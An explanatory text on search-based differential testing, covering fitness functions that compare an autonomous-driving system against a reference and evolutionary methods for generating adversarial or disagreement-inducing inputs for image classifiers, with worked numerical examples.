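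The difference can also lead the search in the wrong direction. Suppose the closing speed can be up to 30 m/s and the gap can be from 10 to 80 metres. At 30 m/s the system needs 120 metres and the reference 93.7, so the difference is 26.3 metres, the largest possible. The search will therefore settle on that speed, where both cars crash at every permitted gap. The witness score instead leads to a gap of 80 metres and a closing speed of about 25 m/s, at which the reference has about 10 metres to spare and the system is about 10 metres short.

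The witness score peaks at a gap of 20.71 metres, where the system hits the other vehicle with a speed difference of 5.6 m/s. The worst avoidable collision is at 18.1 metres, where the reference only just avoids the other vehicle and the system hits it with a speed difference of 7.9 m/s. A tester who cares most about severity can use the witness score until it turns positive, then rank scenarios by impact speed. This moves the search closer to the boundary where the reference also fails, so the reference's result needs more repeats there.

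This assumes that both margins measure the same requirement in the same unit, and that the reference's parameters are right. A wrong braking value would shift the range of 18.08 to 23.33 metres, and the search would then target the shifted range.

### Flat regions

A region of the search space is *flat* if all its scenarios get the same fitness. In a flat region, the algorithm selects parents at random until a mutation happens to land outside it. One cause, as in the braking example, is that both margins change by the same amount, but there are several others.

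Some measurements stop changing once a collision happens. The minimum distance is zero in every crash, so if the tester uses it as the margin, −h_S can never exceed zero. The witness score is then zero whenever the system crashes, whether or not the reference crashes too. The tester can fix this by using negative impact speed as the margin after a collision. The formula then combines metres with metres per second, so it needs a conversion factor. This factor changes where the score peaks but never changes its sign, so a positive score still means that the system failed and the reference did not.

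In other scenarios, the car and the other road user barely interact. If a pedestrian walks past well behind the car, neither system brakes, so the two runs are identical and the difference is zero. The witness score still has a slope, because it equals the negative of the distance at which the two pass each other. On a larger map even that slope may be useless, because vehicles on separate roads can approach each other without being able to collide. It could help to use the intermediate goal of Chen and colleagues, who count how often two vehicles reach the same place within a few seconds of each other. A tester could first search for such conflicts with the system alone and add the reference only after finding some.

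The witness score also has a flat region, because it depends only on the smaller of its two terms. Two scenarios with h_R = −3 both score −3, even if the system is 1 metre short in one and 10 metres short in the other. With only a few scenarios in each generation, such ties are a minor problem, and the tester can break them with the signed difference.

### Two objectives instead of one score

A multi-objective algorithm such as NSGA-II can treat the margins separately, with one objective raising h_R and another lowering h_S. A scenario that is very good on one objective can then survive long enough to pass on its parameters.

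In the braking example, however, this works badly. A longer gap always improves h_R and worsens the other objective, so no gap dominates any other. All gaps therefore count as acceptable trade-offs, and the algorithm selects for variety. Ten gaps spread evenly from 10 to 80 metres include 17.8 and 25.6 metres but nothing in between, so they miss the entire range in which only the system crashes.

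The cause is that the objectives give credit for safety or danger that the tester has no use for. Once the reference clears the other vehicle by a metre, another 50 metres of clearance prove nothing more. Two changes deal with this:

- *Cap the objectives.* With a cap of 1 metre, the algorithm raises min(h_R, 1) and min(−h_S, 1). Every gap from 19.08 to 22.33 metres reaches the maximum on both and dominates every gap outside that range. Inside the range the scores are flat, which leaves room for a third objective such as variety or impact speed.
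- *Turn one objective into a constraint.* The algorithm lowers h_S but ranks any scenario in which h_R is below 1 metre behind all those that meet this condition. Among scenarios that don't meet it, a higher h_R is better. The search then ends at a gap of 19.08 metres, where the system is 4.25 metres short.

The constraint suits a tester who uses the reference only to show that a safe run was possible, since it requires only that the reference's run be safe enough. It also makes the result depend heavily on one threshold. If the reference's margin varies by half a metre between runs, a threshold of 1 metre leaves little room for error.

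### Searching for the collision and the way out together

The reference can change during the search. In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) tested an industrial path planner and let the search choose the reference's settings. The planner lists possible paths, scores each one using a set of weights, and follows the path with the best score, so a planner with different weights may choose a different path. The team calls a collision avoidable if the planner would avoid it with some other set of weights, so no expert has to judge how a good driver would have behaved.

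Calò and colleagues compared two ways of finding avoidable collisions. The sequential approach, which follows industrial practice, first searches for a collision and then for weights that avoid it. The combined approach searches for both at once. It found more avoidable collisions, including some when the sequential approach found none. Calò and colleagues explain that the first step of the sequential approach may find collisions so severe that no weights can prevent them.

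The braking example illustrates this if the tester can set the system's reaction time anywhere from 0.8 to 1.5 seconds while the brakes stay the same. With the fastest setting, the car needs a gap of 16.33 metres. The sequential approach first searches for the most dangerous scenario and ends at the shortest permitted gap, 10 metres, which is 6.33 metres too short even for the fastest setting. The second search therefore can't succeed, however long it runs. The first search may have simulated a gap of 21 metres along the way, at which a reaction time of 1.2 seconds avoids the collision with 0.67 metres to spare, but it will have discarded that scenario in favour of more dangerous ones.

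In the combined approach from Calò, Liu and colleagues' *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, each member of the population consists of a scenario and a set of alternative weights. One objective of the search is to make the scenario much more dangerous for the original planner than for the one with the alternative weights, and the other is to keep those weights close to the original ones.

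A difference in danger is signed, so its usefulness depends on how the tester measures danger. If the tester used the distance margin, the difference would be the same at every gap. Impact speed works much better because it is zero in every safe run. The table compares the original reaction time of 1.5 seconds with an alternative of 0.8 seconds.

| Gap (m) | Impact speed, original (m/s) | Impact speed, alternative (m/s) | Difference (m/s) |
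|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 16.4 | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference is largest just above 16.33 metres, where the alternative first avoids the collision. A drawback is that the function is flat for gaps above 23.33 metres, where both runs are safe and the difference is zero. A gap of 15 metres, where both settings crash, also scores almost as well as one of 20, so the tester still has to check the verdicts.

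The objective of keeping the weights similar limits how extreme the alternative can become. At a gap of 21 metres, a reaction time just under 1.27 seconds is enough, while at 17 metres the system would have to react in less than 0.87 seconds. An engineer would probably find the smaller change more informative because it suggests a realistic adjustment.

Similar weights can still be tailored to a single scenario. For example, if the planner hits a pedestrian who comes from the left, the search might find weights that favour paths further to the right. These avoid the pedestrian but would steer the car into a cyclist on the right in another scenario. Calò and colleagues call this overfitting. In a follow-up study, also from 2020, they combined several scenarios with one set of weights in each member of the population. The weights have to reduce the danger in all of these scenarios, so steering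 right scores lower if it causes the collision with the cyclist. Each evaluation needs more simulations, because the tester has to run every scenario in the group with both sets of weights.

Even weights that pass this stricter test are not necessarily better overall. The same group concluded that no configuration of the planner is best everywhere, and built a version that changes its weights while driving. If the search finds no weights that avoid a collision, a path that the planner never lists might still have avoided it.

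*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* has a similar aim and uses large-scale search. It places the planner among simulated road users with varied behaviour, generates scenarios that end in collisions, and proposes methods for identifying which collisions were avoidable.

### CoCoMagic: two populations and one difference

CoCoMagic also uses a difference as its fitness, in this case the difference in how severely each version violates a metamorphic relation. It is based on CoCoMEGA, a method for testing a single driving system that Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues introduced in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024). CoCoMEGA searches for a scenario s and an alteration q such that the system violates a relation between the original and the altered scenario. Running it separately on two versions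 would find severe violations in each, but these could be equally severe in both and so reveal nothing about the update.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues first calculate the extent of the violation, E. Take a relation under which steering should stay the same when another car appears, with a tolerance of 1 degree. If the steering angle at three matching moments is 2, 2 and 2 degrees in the original scenario and 2, 4 and 6 degrees in the altered one, the changes are 0, 2 and 4 degrees. Subtracting the tolerance from each and taking the average gives E = 1. A negative E means that the version satisfies the relation. The fitness of the pair is

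Diff(s, q) = | max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0) |

The two versions may drive quite differently and still score zero, as long as each satisfies the relation.

The search then proceeds as follows:

1. It creates a population of five scenarios and another of five alterations. It also keeps an archive of three from each population, made up of the fittest member and others chosen for variety.
2. It pairs each scenario with the archived alterations and each alteration with the archived scenarios, and runs both versions on every new pair.
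3. Each scenario or alteration receives the highest fitness of any pair it belongs to. A scenario whose three pairs score 0.1, 1.4 and 0.3 gets 1.4, because one effective alteration is enough to make it useful.
4. If a pair is too unlike the recorded scenarios, the algorithm lowers the fitness. It also acts against near-duplicates, so that one good scenario doesn't take over the population.
5. Selection, crossover and mutation produce the next generation of each population separately. Crossover and mutation change weather, objects and traffic but leave the car's own route alone.

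The realism penalty in step 4 relies on about 800 scenarios that the team recorded while the driving system completed standard routes. If d is the distance from the pair to the nearest recorded scenario and θ is the permitted distance, then for d above θ the algorithm divides the fitness by

e^(6.66 · (d − θ))

Exceeding the limit by 0.1 roughly halves the fitness, and exceeding it by 0.3 divides it by more than seven. Only the scenario closer to the recordings counts in each pair, so a pair with an ordinary original can avoid any penalty even if the altered scenario is very unusual. The recordings come from the CARLA simulator, so a low distance means that a test resembles other simulated drives, not necessarily that it is realistic on the road.

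On its own, the penalty reduced the average distance to the recordings by only 7% and the number of distinct tests by 4%. When the team also started the search from recorded scenarios, the distance fell by 47%, but the number of distinct tests fell by 34% and their average fitness dropped from 1.41 to 0.91. Testers therefore face a tradeoff between tests that resemble the recordings and tests that expose large differences.

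### How well the search worked

The team tested InterFuser, a learned system that drives using cameras and a laser scanner. They compared the original model, which served as the reference, with a version retrained on additional data. Random search, a standard genetic algorithm with one population, and CoCoMagic each had ten runs of 500 scenario evaluations. The table gives results for five relations under which the car should slow down, for example when a pedestrian appears or rain begins.

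| Method | Mean fitness | Average time per run (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoMagic | 1.55 | 7.4 |
| Standard genetic algorithm | 1.01 | 9.0 |
| Random search | 1.11 | 8.9 |

The means exclude tests with a fitness below 0.25. In one of CoCoMagic's tests, a pedestrian stood on a crossing and the weather changed from clear to rain. The original version stopped at a safe distance, while the retrained one kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian, a violation of 1.14.

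The standard genetic algorithm used the same fitness function as CoCoMagic, but its mean was slightly below random search's. So the difference in violations was not enough by itself to guide a plain search with a population of five. One possible reason is that max(E, 0) creates a flat region. If neither version violates the relation, the fitness is zero, however close one of them came to violating it. Splitting the search into two populations probably helped, but CoCoMagic also had archives and protection against duplicates, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

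CoCoMagic's lead also depends on how different two tests must be to count separately. When the required distance was low or moderate, it found the most distinct tests, and in one typical setting it found nearly twice as many as either of the other methods. But the standard algorithm found the most when tests had to be at least 2.4 apart on the team's distance scale and the required fitness was 1.8 or less. That distance is strict, since requiring 2.2 already eliminates about half of all tests, but the result matters to a tester who wants a few very different failures rather than many variations on the same one.

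Chance differences between runs can inflate any of these scores. Suppose a tester compares two identical versions whose margins each vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 0.71 metres. Among 500 scenarios, the largest absolute difference would be about 2.3 metres, and the search would rank it as the best result.

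To limit this problem, Yousefizadeh and colleagues ran each test once and repeated it twice if the violation exceeded 0.2, then took the median of the three values. Across two sets of relations, CoCoMagic's first runs produced 412 differences above 0.2, and 53 of these (12.9%) disappeared after the repeats. The rule cannot correct a first score that falls to 0.2 or below by chance, because that test is not repeated.

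### Improvements score as highly as faults

Because CoCoMagic's fitness function takes an absolute value, an update that repairs a fault gets the same score as one that introduces it. These invented values all give a fitness of 1.14.

| E_old | E_new | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.14 | The update introduced a violation |
| 1.14 | 0 | The update removed a violation |
| 2.00 | 3.14 | Both versions violate the relation, the new one more severely |

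The search can therefore devote much of its effort to breeding from scenarios in which the new version is better. The team considers the direction of the difference only afterwards, when it extracts rules describing where the versions differ. Two of the seven example rules it published describe improvements.

An unsigned score is reasonable if the tester wants a balanced picture of an update before deciding whether to release it, or doesn't know which of two systems is better. For finding new faults, the tester can simply remove the absolute value, which gives the second row a score of −1.14. The third row still scores 1.14, even though the old version was no witness to safe behaviour. A stricter choice applies the witness score to the violations and keeps their negative values:

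min(−E_old, E_new)

This is positive only if the old version satisfies the relation and the new one violates it, so the third row scores −2. It also gives the search some direction where neither version has failed yet. A scenario with E_old = −0.5 and E_new = −0.1 scores −0.1 and ranks above one with E_new = −0.4. CoCoMagic's formula gives both zero.

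## Evolving adversarial inputs for learned models

Evolutionary search can also produce *adversarial inputs*, which are inputs altered to make a learned model err. An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each class. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An evolutionary algorithm can change some of these numbers, run the classifier on the altered image and compute the fitness from the probabilities. Running a classifier takes a fraction of a second, so a tester can run it thousands of times for a single image.

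### What the search needs from the model

A tester who has a model's internal weights can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would alter each of the model's output probabilities. Following the gradient is usually the fastest way to find an input that the model gets wrong. But companies often keep the weights secret and let users see only the outputs. Evolutionary search can work from the outputs alone, since it requires only a comparison of which of two inputs scored higher. It also works when a drawing program or a driving simulator turns the numbers that the algorithm changes into the model's input, as long as the tester can run the whole chain.

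The search needs outputs that show whether a change to the input helped. If a model returns only the most likely class, the search gets no guidance until that class changes. With probabilities, a drop from 95% to 80% for the original class shows that the change was in the right direction. Models that answer questions about an image in sentences are harder to search, because the tester must first turn the answers into a score. One option is to ask a question with a few fixed answers and use the probability of each, if the provider discloses it.

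### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, tested how often changing a single pixel is enough to change a classifier's answer. For a targeted attack, in which the tester chooses the wrong class in advance, the search works as follows:

1. It creates 400 random candidates. Each consists of five numbers: the pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its new red, green and blue values.
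2. For each candidate, it picks three members of the population at random, x_r1, x_r2 and x_r3, and creates a child: x_r1 + F(x_r2 − x_r3). The factor F is 0.5.
3. It makes the child's change to the original image and runs the classifier. The fitness is the probability of the chosen wrong class.
4. The child replaces its parent, the candidate with the same number in the population, if it is fitter.
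5. The search ends after 100 generations, or earlier if the wrong class exceeds a probability of 50%.

Suppose the three members are (12, 20, 200, 40, 90), (18, 10, 250, 100, 30) and (10, 14, 150, 60, 50). The second minus the third is (8, −4, 100, 40, −20). Adding half of this to the first gives the child (16, 18, 250, 60, 80), a strong red at a nearby position. The paper prints a plus sign between x_r2 and x_r3, presumably by mistake, since the child's red value would then be 400, above the maximum of 255.

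The differences between candidates set the size of the steps, so the steps are large while the candidates are spread across the image and shrink as the candidates gather around a promising pixel. Each child competes only with its own parent, so one good candidate can't quickly take over the population.

This algorithm is called *differential evolution*, after the differences between candidates. It is unrelated to differential testing.

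Su and colleagues attacked three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as dog, ship and truck. They first used the Kaggle website's version of the test images, which includes blurred, rotated and otherwise altered copies, and later repeated the attack on the original images. The table shows the share of images for which changing one pixel changed the network's answer.

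| Network | Kaggle images, evolutionary search | Kaggle images, random search | Original images, evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All convolution network | 69% | 50% | 23% |
| Network in Network | 73% | 42% | 35% |
| VGG16 | 64% | 16% | 31% |

The search needed 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations per adversarial image on average. On larger images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, it succeeded against the network AlexNet for 16% of 150 images. All four networks date from 2012 to 2014, so these rates are not estimates for current models.

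The comparison with random search is hard to judge because the paper mentions 100 random changes per image, but also an equal budget of 80,000 evaluations for both methods. If random search had only 100 tries per image, the evolutionary search had a large advantage, and random search's 50% on the first network is remarkably high.

The large gap between the results on the Kaggle and the original images is partly due to how Su and colleagues defined the correct answer. For the Kaggle images, they used the network's prediction before the change. The networks were right about 85% to 88% of the time, so some of these labels were wrong, and a changed answer could be a correction. For the original images, they attacked only those the network had classified correctly. They also ran a smaller search and slightly altered two of the networks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the labels alone.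 A follow-up, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), also counts an attack as successful only if the network had classified the image correctly.

A change to one pixel can still be visible. In the successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks, the pixel's colour values moved by 123 to 145 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255, which can leave a bright dot. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) includes the size of the change in the fitness function. Its attack alters five pixels, but by only about 19 per colour value.

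### DeepXplore: other models as the reference

The one-pixel attack compares the model's output with the label of the unmodified image, not with the output of a second system. It relies on the metamorphic relation that changing one pixel must not change the class. This is a safe assumption, since changing one pixel out of 1,024 can hardly turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a ship, but it restricts the search to a tiny part of the possible failures. With larger changes, the tester needs more evidence that the model is at fault, such as disagreement with a second model trained for the same task.

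Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, compared three models for each of five tasks, including recognising objects, steering a car and detecting malicious software. Their tool starts from an input on which all three agree, picks one model at random and changes the input so that this model abandons the shared answer while the others keep it. It uses gradients rather than evolution, so it needs the weights of every model. If c is the shared answer, F_j the chosen model and F_k each of the others, the tool maximises

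Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

Here F(x)[c] is the probability that a model assigns to c, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The last term rewards activating a neuron n that no earlier test has activated, to make the tests more varied.

The first part is a signed difference, which ranked driving scenarios badly because both cars could crash at its highest values. It causes less trouble with probabilities because they can't leave the range from 0 to 1. With two models, two classes and λ₁ = 1, the ranking can still be wrong. If one model gives "car" 99% and the other 55%, the difference is 0.44 although both answer "car". If they give it 55% and 45%, they disagree, but the difference is only 0.10. However, a difference above 0.5 is possible only if the models disagree, so a search that keeps increasing the difference will reach a disagreement.

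With 2,000 starting inputs, DeepXplore found between 1,969 and 1,996 differences for each of the three ImageNet classifiers, and between 827 and 1,968 for three networks that read handwritten digits. On average it needed about a second per test on a laptop. In one example, a steering model correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, towards the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. This was an open-loop test on a single image, so it doesn't show whether a moving car would have recovered.

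Counts like these are a poor measure of the number of separate faults because, as Pei and colleagues point out, tiny changes to one such image can produce many more with the same cause. When they switched on the reward for new neurons in three experiments with digits, the tool found 10% to 14% fewer differences, but the images were less similar to the originals.

Pei and colleagues labeled the new inputs by letting the models vote and assuming that the majority was right. They acknowledged that the tool can't find an error that all the models make. They considered such errors unlikely for independently trained models, but that assumption needs evidence.

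Differences also become harder to find as the models become more alike. Pei and colleagues trained variants of one digit-recognition network on slightly different data and counted the steps their tool took to find the first difference. The tool took 257 steps on average when 10,000 of the 60,000 training images differed, and 616 when 100 differed. When only one image differed, it found no difference within 1,000 steps.

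### DiffChaser: the original as the reference for a compressed copy

Developers often have to compare models that are almost identical. For example, to run a model on a phone, they may *quantise* it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. The smaller copy usually gives the same answers as the original, and an ordinary test set may miss the few inputs on which they differ.

*DiffChaser* (2019) describes a genetic algorithm for finding such inputs. It is based on the idea that the two models differ mainly where the original is almost undecided between two classes, because a tiny shift in its calculations can then tip the answer. The algorithm therefore looks for undecided images. Its fitness uses the model's raw scores, from which the model computes the probabilities:

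fitness = T(0) − T(k)

T(0) is the highest score, T(k) is the score k places below it, and a lower fitness is better. With k = 1, an image with scores of 6.1 for "5" and 5.9 for "6" has a fitness of 6.1 − 5.9 = 0.2. If quantisation lowers the first score by 0.15 and raises the second by the same amount, the quantised copy classifies the image as "6". An image with scores of 9.0 and 3.0 has a fitness of 6.0, and the same shift does not change its classification.

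DiffChaser begins with 1,000 copies of an image, each with a little random noise. Crossover exchanges pixels between two images, mutation sets some pixels to random values, and a fixed limit keeps each image close to the starting one. If the tester can see both models' scores, the algorithm evolves half the population toward images on which the original model is undecided and the other half toward images on which the model's copy is undecided. The search ends when one model keeps the starting label and the other doesn't. When the wrong answer had to be a particular class, DiffChaser succeeded in 86% of cases with a digit-recognition network and in all cases with a network trained on CIFAR-10.

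*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) objects that this fitness function doesn't measure the difference between the models, and that the search needs thousands of queries to both. In an invented example, each model's margin is its score for the starting label minus its highest score for any other label.

| Image | Margin, original | Margin, compressed copy | DiffChaser fitness on the original (lower is better) | Witness score (higher is better) |
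|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.02 |

If only the original model's scores are available, DiffChaser's fitness function ranks P above Q, even though compression has changed nothing at P. The witness score, min(h_R, −h_S), ranks Q higher because the compressed copy's output is close to changing there. But the witness score also requires the copy's scores, which may not be accessible on a phone. DiffChaser's fitness function is therefore a reasonable fallback for a tester who has only the original's scores.

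Later tools changed other parts of the method. *DiverGet* (2022) reports finding more disagreements between models and their quantised versions than DiffChaser did, with a higher success rate. Which tool found its first disagreement sooner depended on the model. In *DiffGAN*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) combined NSGA-II with a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce new images resembling its training data. They wanted to avoid depending on a supply of starting images or access to the models' internals. They also used the resulting images to train a selector, which can replace a majority vote by predicting which of several models will do best on a given input.

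### DeepJanus: pairs on either side of the boundary

In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) searched for pairs of similar inputs, one that the model handles correctly and one that it does not. These pairs mark the boundary between correct and incorrect behaviour, so they show how close the model's errors lie to ordinary inputs, which a single adversarial image does not. The tester needs only one model, because the nearby correct case serves as the reference.

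The DeepJanus tool changes a description of the input instead of its pixels. It converts a handwritten digit into smooth curves, moves one of the points that control their shape, and redraws the digit. To test a lane-keeping system in the BeamNG simulator, it moves points that define the road's center line. The results look like handwriting or roads, whereas random pixel changes produce noise.

NSGA-II then works with two objectives. The first, which it maximises, is

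f₁ = distance to the nearest pair already found − k · distance between the two members

This favours pairs that differ from earlier ones but whose two members are almost the same. The second objective, which it minimises, uses a number *eval* that is positive when the model behaves correctly and negative when it does not. For digits, *eval* is the probability of the right class minus the highest probability of any other class. For driving, it is half the lane width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane centre.

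f₂ = eval(m₁) · eval(m₂) if the product is positive, otherwise −1

For two correct inputs with values of 0.6 and 0.1, f₂ is 0.06. If the second value falls to −0.1, the inputs lie on opposite sides of the boundary and f₂ is −1. It is still −1 if the second value falls to −0.9, so making the error worse does not improve f₂.

Riccio and Tonella applied this to an accurate and a weak version of each system. The accurate digit network classified 99% of ordinary test images correctly, and the weak one 84%. The weak lane-keeping system had trained on a single winding road. People looked at the misclassified images. The roads had to meet a US guideline for the sharpest bend allowed at the car's speed.

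| System | Misclassified images or failed roads examined | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate digit network | 90 | 69 |
| Weak digit network | 90 | 82 |
| Accurate lane keeping | 142 | 1 |
| Weak lane keeping | 229 | 56 |

When the accurate lane-keeping system left its lane, it was almost always on a road that engineers should not build. The weak one also failed on 56 acceptable roads, and those are the failures to fix. The difference between the digit networks is smaller, but people were also much less confident about the images that the accurate network misclassified. In 100 comparisons of one image from each network, both assessors found the weak network's image easier to read 77 times and the accurate network's only 4 times.

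### When an evolved image changes class

Of the 90 images on which the accurate digit network failed, people read 21 as a different digit from the one the search started with. The tool still counts these as errors because it compares the network's output with the starting label. If a 5 has turned into a 6 and the network outputs "6", the tool records an error even though the network is right.

A search that rewards only misclassification looks for such images. In this invented example, the fitness is the highest probability of any other digit minus the probability of "5".

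| Image | People see | Probability of "5" | Probability of "6" | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 95% | 5% | −0.90 |
| B | 5 | 45% | 55% | 0.10 |
| C | 6 | 2% | 98% | 0.96 |

B is the only error, but C has by far the highest fitness. A driving search that rewards only danger drifts towards unavoidable collisions in the same way. DeepJanus limits this drift because it looks for pairs of similar inputs on opposite sides of the boundary. A and C are too far apart to qualify, and B and C are on the same side. This stops helping once the network is so good that its boundary runs through images that people can't read either. The share of false failures therefore tends to rise as the model improves, and testers of strong models can expect to discard more of what they find.

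Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often this happens. They ran five generators on single classifiers and showed the misclassified images to 220 people recruited online, with two people assessing each image. An image was *valid* if both could assign it to some class of the task, and it *preserved its label* if that class was the starting one. The starting class was "5" for MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and "pizza" for ImageNet.

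DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, while Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the numbers inside a generative model, which then produces a new image. In each cell, the first figure is the share of images that were valid, and the second is the share of valid images that kept their label.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
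| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | Not tested |

A valid image can easily have the wrong label. Sinvad produced 100 house-number images with a starting label of 5 that the classifier didn't read as a 5. The two assessors agreed on the validity of 74 of them and considered 67 valid, but found that only about 6 still showed a 5. A tester who trusted the starting label would have reported all 100 as errors.

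No generator was best on every dataset. DeepJanus did well on handwriting, which curves describe accurately, but on house numbers it discarded the colours and kept only black-and-white outlines. DLFuzz makes small changes to pixels and nearly always produced valid images, but people judged that half of its valid house numbers had changed class. These photographs are small and blurred, so a little noise may make one digit look like another. The ImageNet figures come from one class and only 20 images per generator. All the percentages exclude images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity, which were about a quarter or more of the house numbers.

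Software can do only part of the checking. Riccio and Tonella tried two automatic validators that learn to reconstruct the classifier's training images and reject any image they reconstruct badly. Their verdicts matched people's in 78% of cases. On ImageNet, they accepted every image, including Sinvad images that people found meaningless. On SVHN, they rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's images, although people could read 61% of them. Neither validator checks whether an image still belongs to its starting class.

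A tester can make an image's label more reliable by restricting what the search may change. Riccio and Tonella suggest limiting the total distance from the starting image, because many small steps can add up to a large change. This limit rules out unusual inputs, however. They also suggest using a generative model to create new images, discarding the invalid ones, and then searching for errors by making small pixel changes to the rest. People should label the remaining images before this search so that it starts from correct labels.

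For some kinds of input, the tester can allow only changes that keep the label correct. When Pei and colleagues tested detectors of malicious Android apps, they allowed DeepXplore only to add entries to the file that declares an app's components and permissions. The code stayed the same and the app lost no permissions, so a malicious app remained malicious and nobody had to judge whether the altered version still looked like malware. The tool found 2,000 differences for each of the three detectors.

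If a compressed model and its original classify an image differently, compression has changed the model's behaviour, whether or not the image's starting label still applies. The label matters only for deciding which model is wrong. Suppose the search turns a 5 into a 6, and the original classifies it as a 6 while the compressed model still classifies it as a 5. The original is wrong according to the starting label, but the compressed model has actually misclassified the image. If people can't tell which digit the image shows, the disagreement is evidence that the behaviour changed, but not that either model is wrong.

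## What happens when the reference is wrong

A person can settle a disagreement about a digit by looking at the image. Disagreements about driving are harder to settle, and a search produces too many of either kind for anyone to inspect them all. Testers therefore need to know how a faulty reference affects the results, which depends mainly on whether the reference defines correct behavior or only provides evidence of it.

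### Two uses of the same run

Errors in the reference cause false alarms when the system does better and hide failures when the system makes the same mistake. Suppose a tester uses the reference to decide when the car should start to brake, and allows a difference of 0.2 seconds. If the reference reacts after 1.15 seconds, a system that reacts after 0.8 seconds fails the test, although it is safer. If the reference reacts after 1.6 seconds, a system that reacts after 1.5 seconds passes, even if both cars hit the vehicle ahead.

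As a witness, the reference needs only one safe run in the scenario, as long as two conditions hold:

- The behaviour was attainable. The reference braked no harder than the real car could on that road, reacted no faster than a good system could, and used no information that the system under test lacked.
- The run was safe. The tester should establish this from the true positions in the simulator, because a reference whose sensors miss a pedestrian will also report a safe run.

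Under these conditions, a faulty reference can't cause a false alarm. It can still crash where a better driver would not have, which leaves the tester without a run showing that the crash was avoidable, so the tester may miss a failure. The comparison can therefore guide the search even if the reference drives badly, but it misleads the search if the reference drives better than any real car could.

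### A slow reference and an impossibly good one

In the example of a car closing at 10 m/s on a slower vehicle, the system under test needs a gap of 23.33 metres to avoid a collision, while driver model 1 needs 18.08 metres. If we take driver model 1 as the attainable standard, collisions at gaps shorter than 18.08 metres are unavoidable, and the system's true failures lie between 18.08 and 23.33 metres. The table adds two faulty references. The fitness is the witness score, which is the smaller of the reference's margin and the system's shortfall.

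| Reference | Reaction (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Gap needed (m) | Gaps where only the system crashes (m) | Fitness peak (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.6 | 7.6 | 22.58 | 22.58 to 23.33 | 22.96 |
| Attainable standard | 1.15 | 7.6 | 18.08 | 18.08 to 23.33 | 20.71 |
| Impossibly good | 0.3 | 9.0 | 8.56 | 8.56 to 23.33 | 15.94 |

The slow reference hides 4.5 of the 5.25 metres in which the system fails, or 86%. The fitness still rises towards the remaining 0.75-metre strip from both sides and peaks at 22.96 metres, where the system does fail.

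The slow reference hides the worst part of the range. At 22.58 metres the system hits the other vehicle with a speed difference of 3.0 m/s, compared with 7.9 m/s at 18.1 metres. The peak score is also only 0.38 metres, so if margins vary by half a metre between runs, the tester needs many repeats to confirm the discrepancy. If the reference is slower than the system, needing 25 metres for example, the score never turns positive, and the tester can't tell this result from that of a faultless system.

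The impossibly good reference hides no failures, but at 64% of the gaps where it reports a discrepancy, the collision is unavoidable. These include the peak at 15.94 metres, where even a vehicle meeting the attainable standard would hit the other vehicle with a speed difference of 5.7 m/s. If the tester ranks discrepancies by impact speed, the search moves even further from anything an engineer could fix.

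Small exaggerations do less harm. The peak lies halfway between the two systems' required gaps, so it remains a true failure until the reference's required gap falls below about 12.8 metres. But some of the discrepancies around the peak would be unavoidable collisions, so the tester would still have to check each one.

### Error rates for yes-or-no verdicts

With learned models there is often no simulator to confirm that an output was safe, and the tester has only the comparison. Suppose two models decide whether an image contains a pedestrian. Let p_S be the system's error rate, p_R the reference's error rate, and c the rate of common failure, at which both are wrong on the same image. Since there are only two possible answers, two wrong models always agree. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the rate of discrepancies is

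(p_S − c) + (p_R − c) = p_S + p_R − 2c

The share of discrepancies in which the system is at fault is

(p_S − c) / (p_S + p_R − 2c)

and the share of the system's failures that the comparison exposes is

1 − c/p_S

Suppose the system is wrong on 2% of images and the reference on 1%. If their errors are independent, c is 2% × 1% = 0.02%. The table compares this case with one in which c is 0.8%, for 100,000 random images.

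| | Independent errors | c = 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the system is wrong | 1,980 | 1,200 |
| Only the reference is wrong | 980 | 200 |
| Both are wrong | 20 | 800 |
| System at fault among discrepancies | 67% | 86% |
| System's failures exposed | 99% | 60% |

In the second case, the comparison misses 40% of the system's failures, but a tester who inspects the discrepancies will find fewer false alarms and may conclude that the reference is better.

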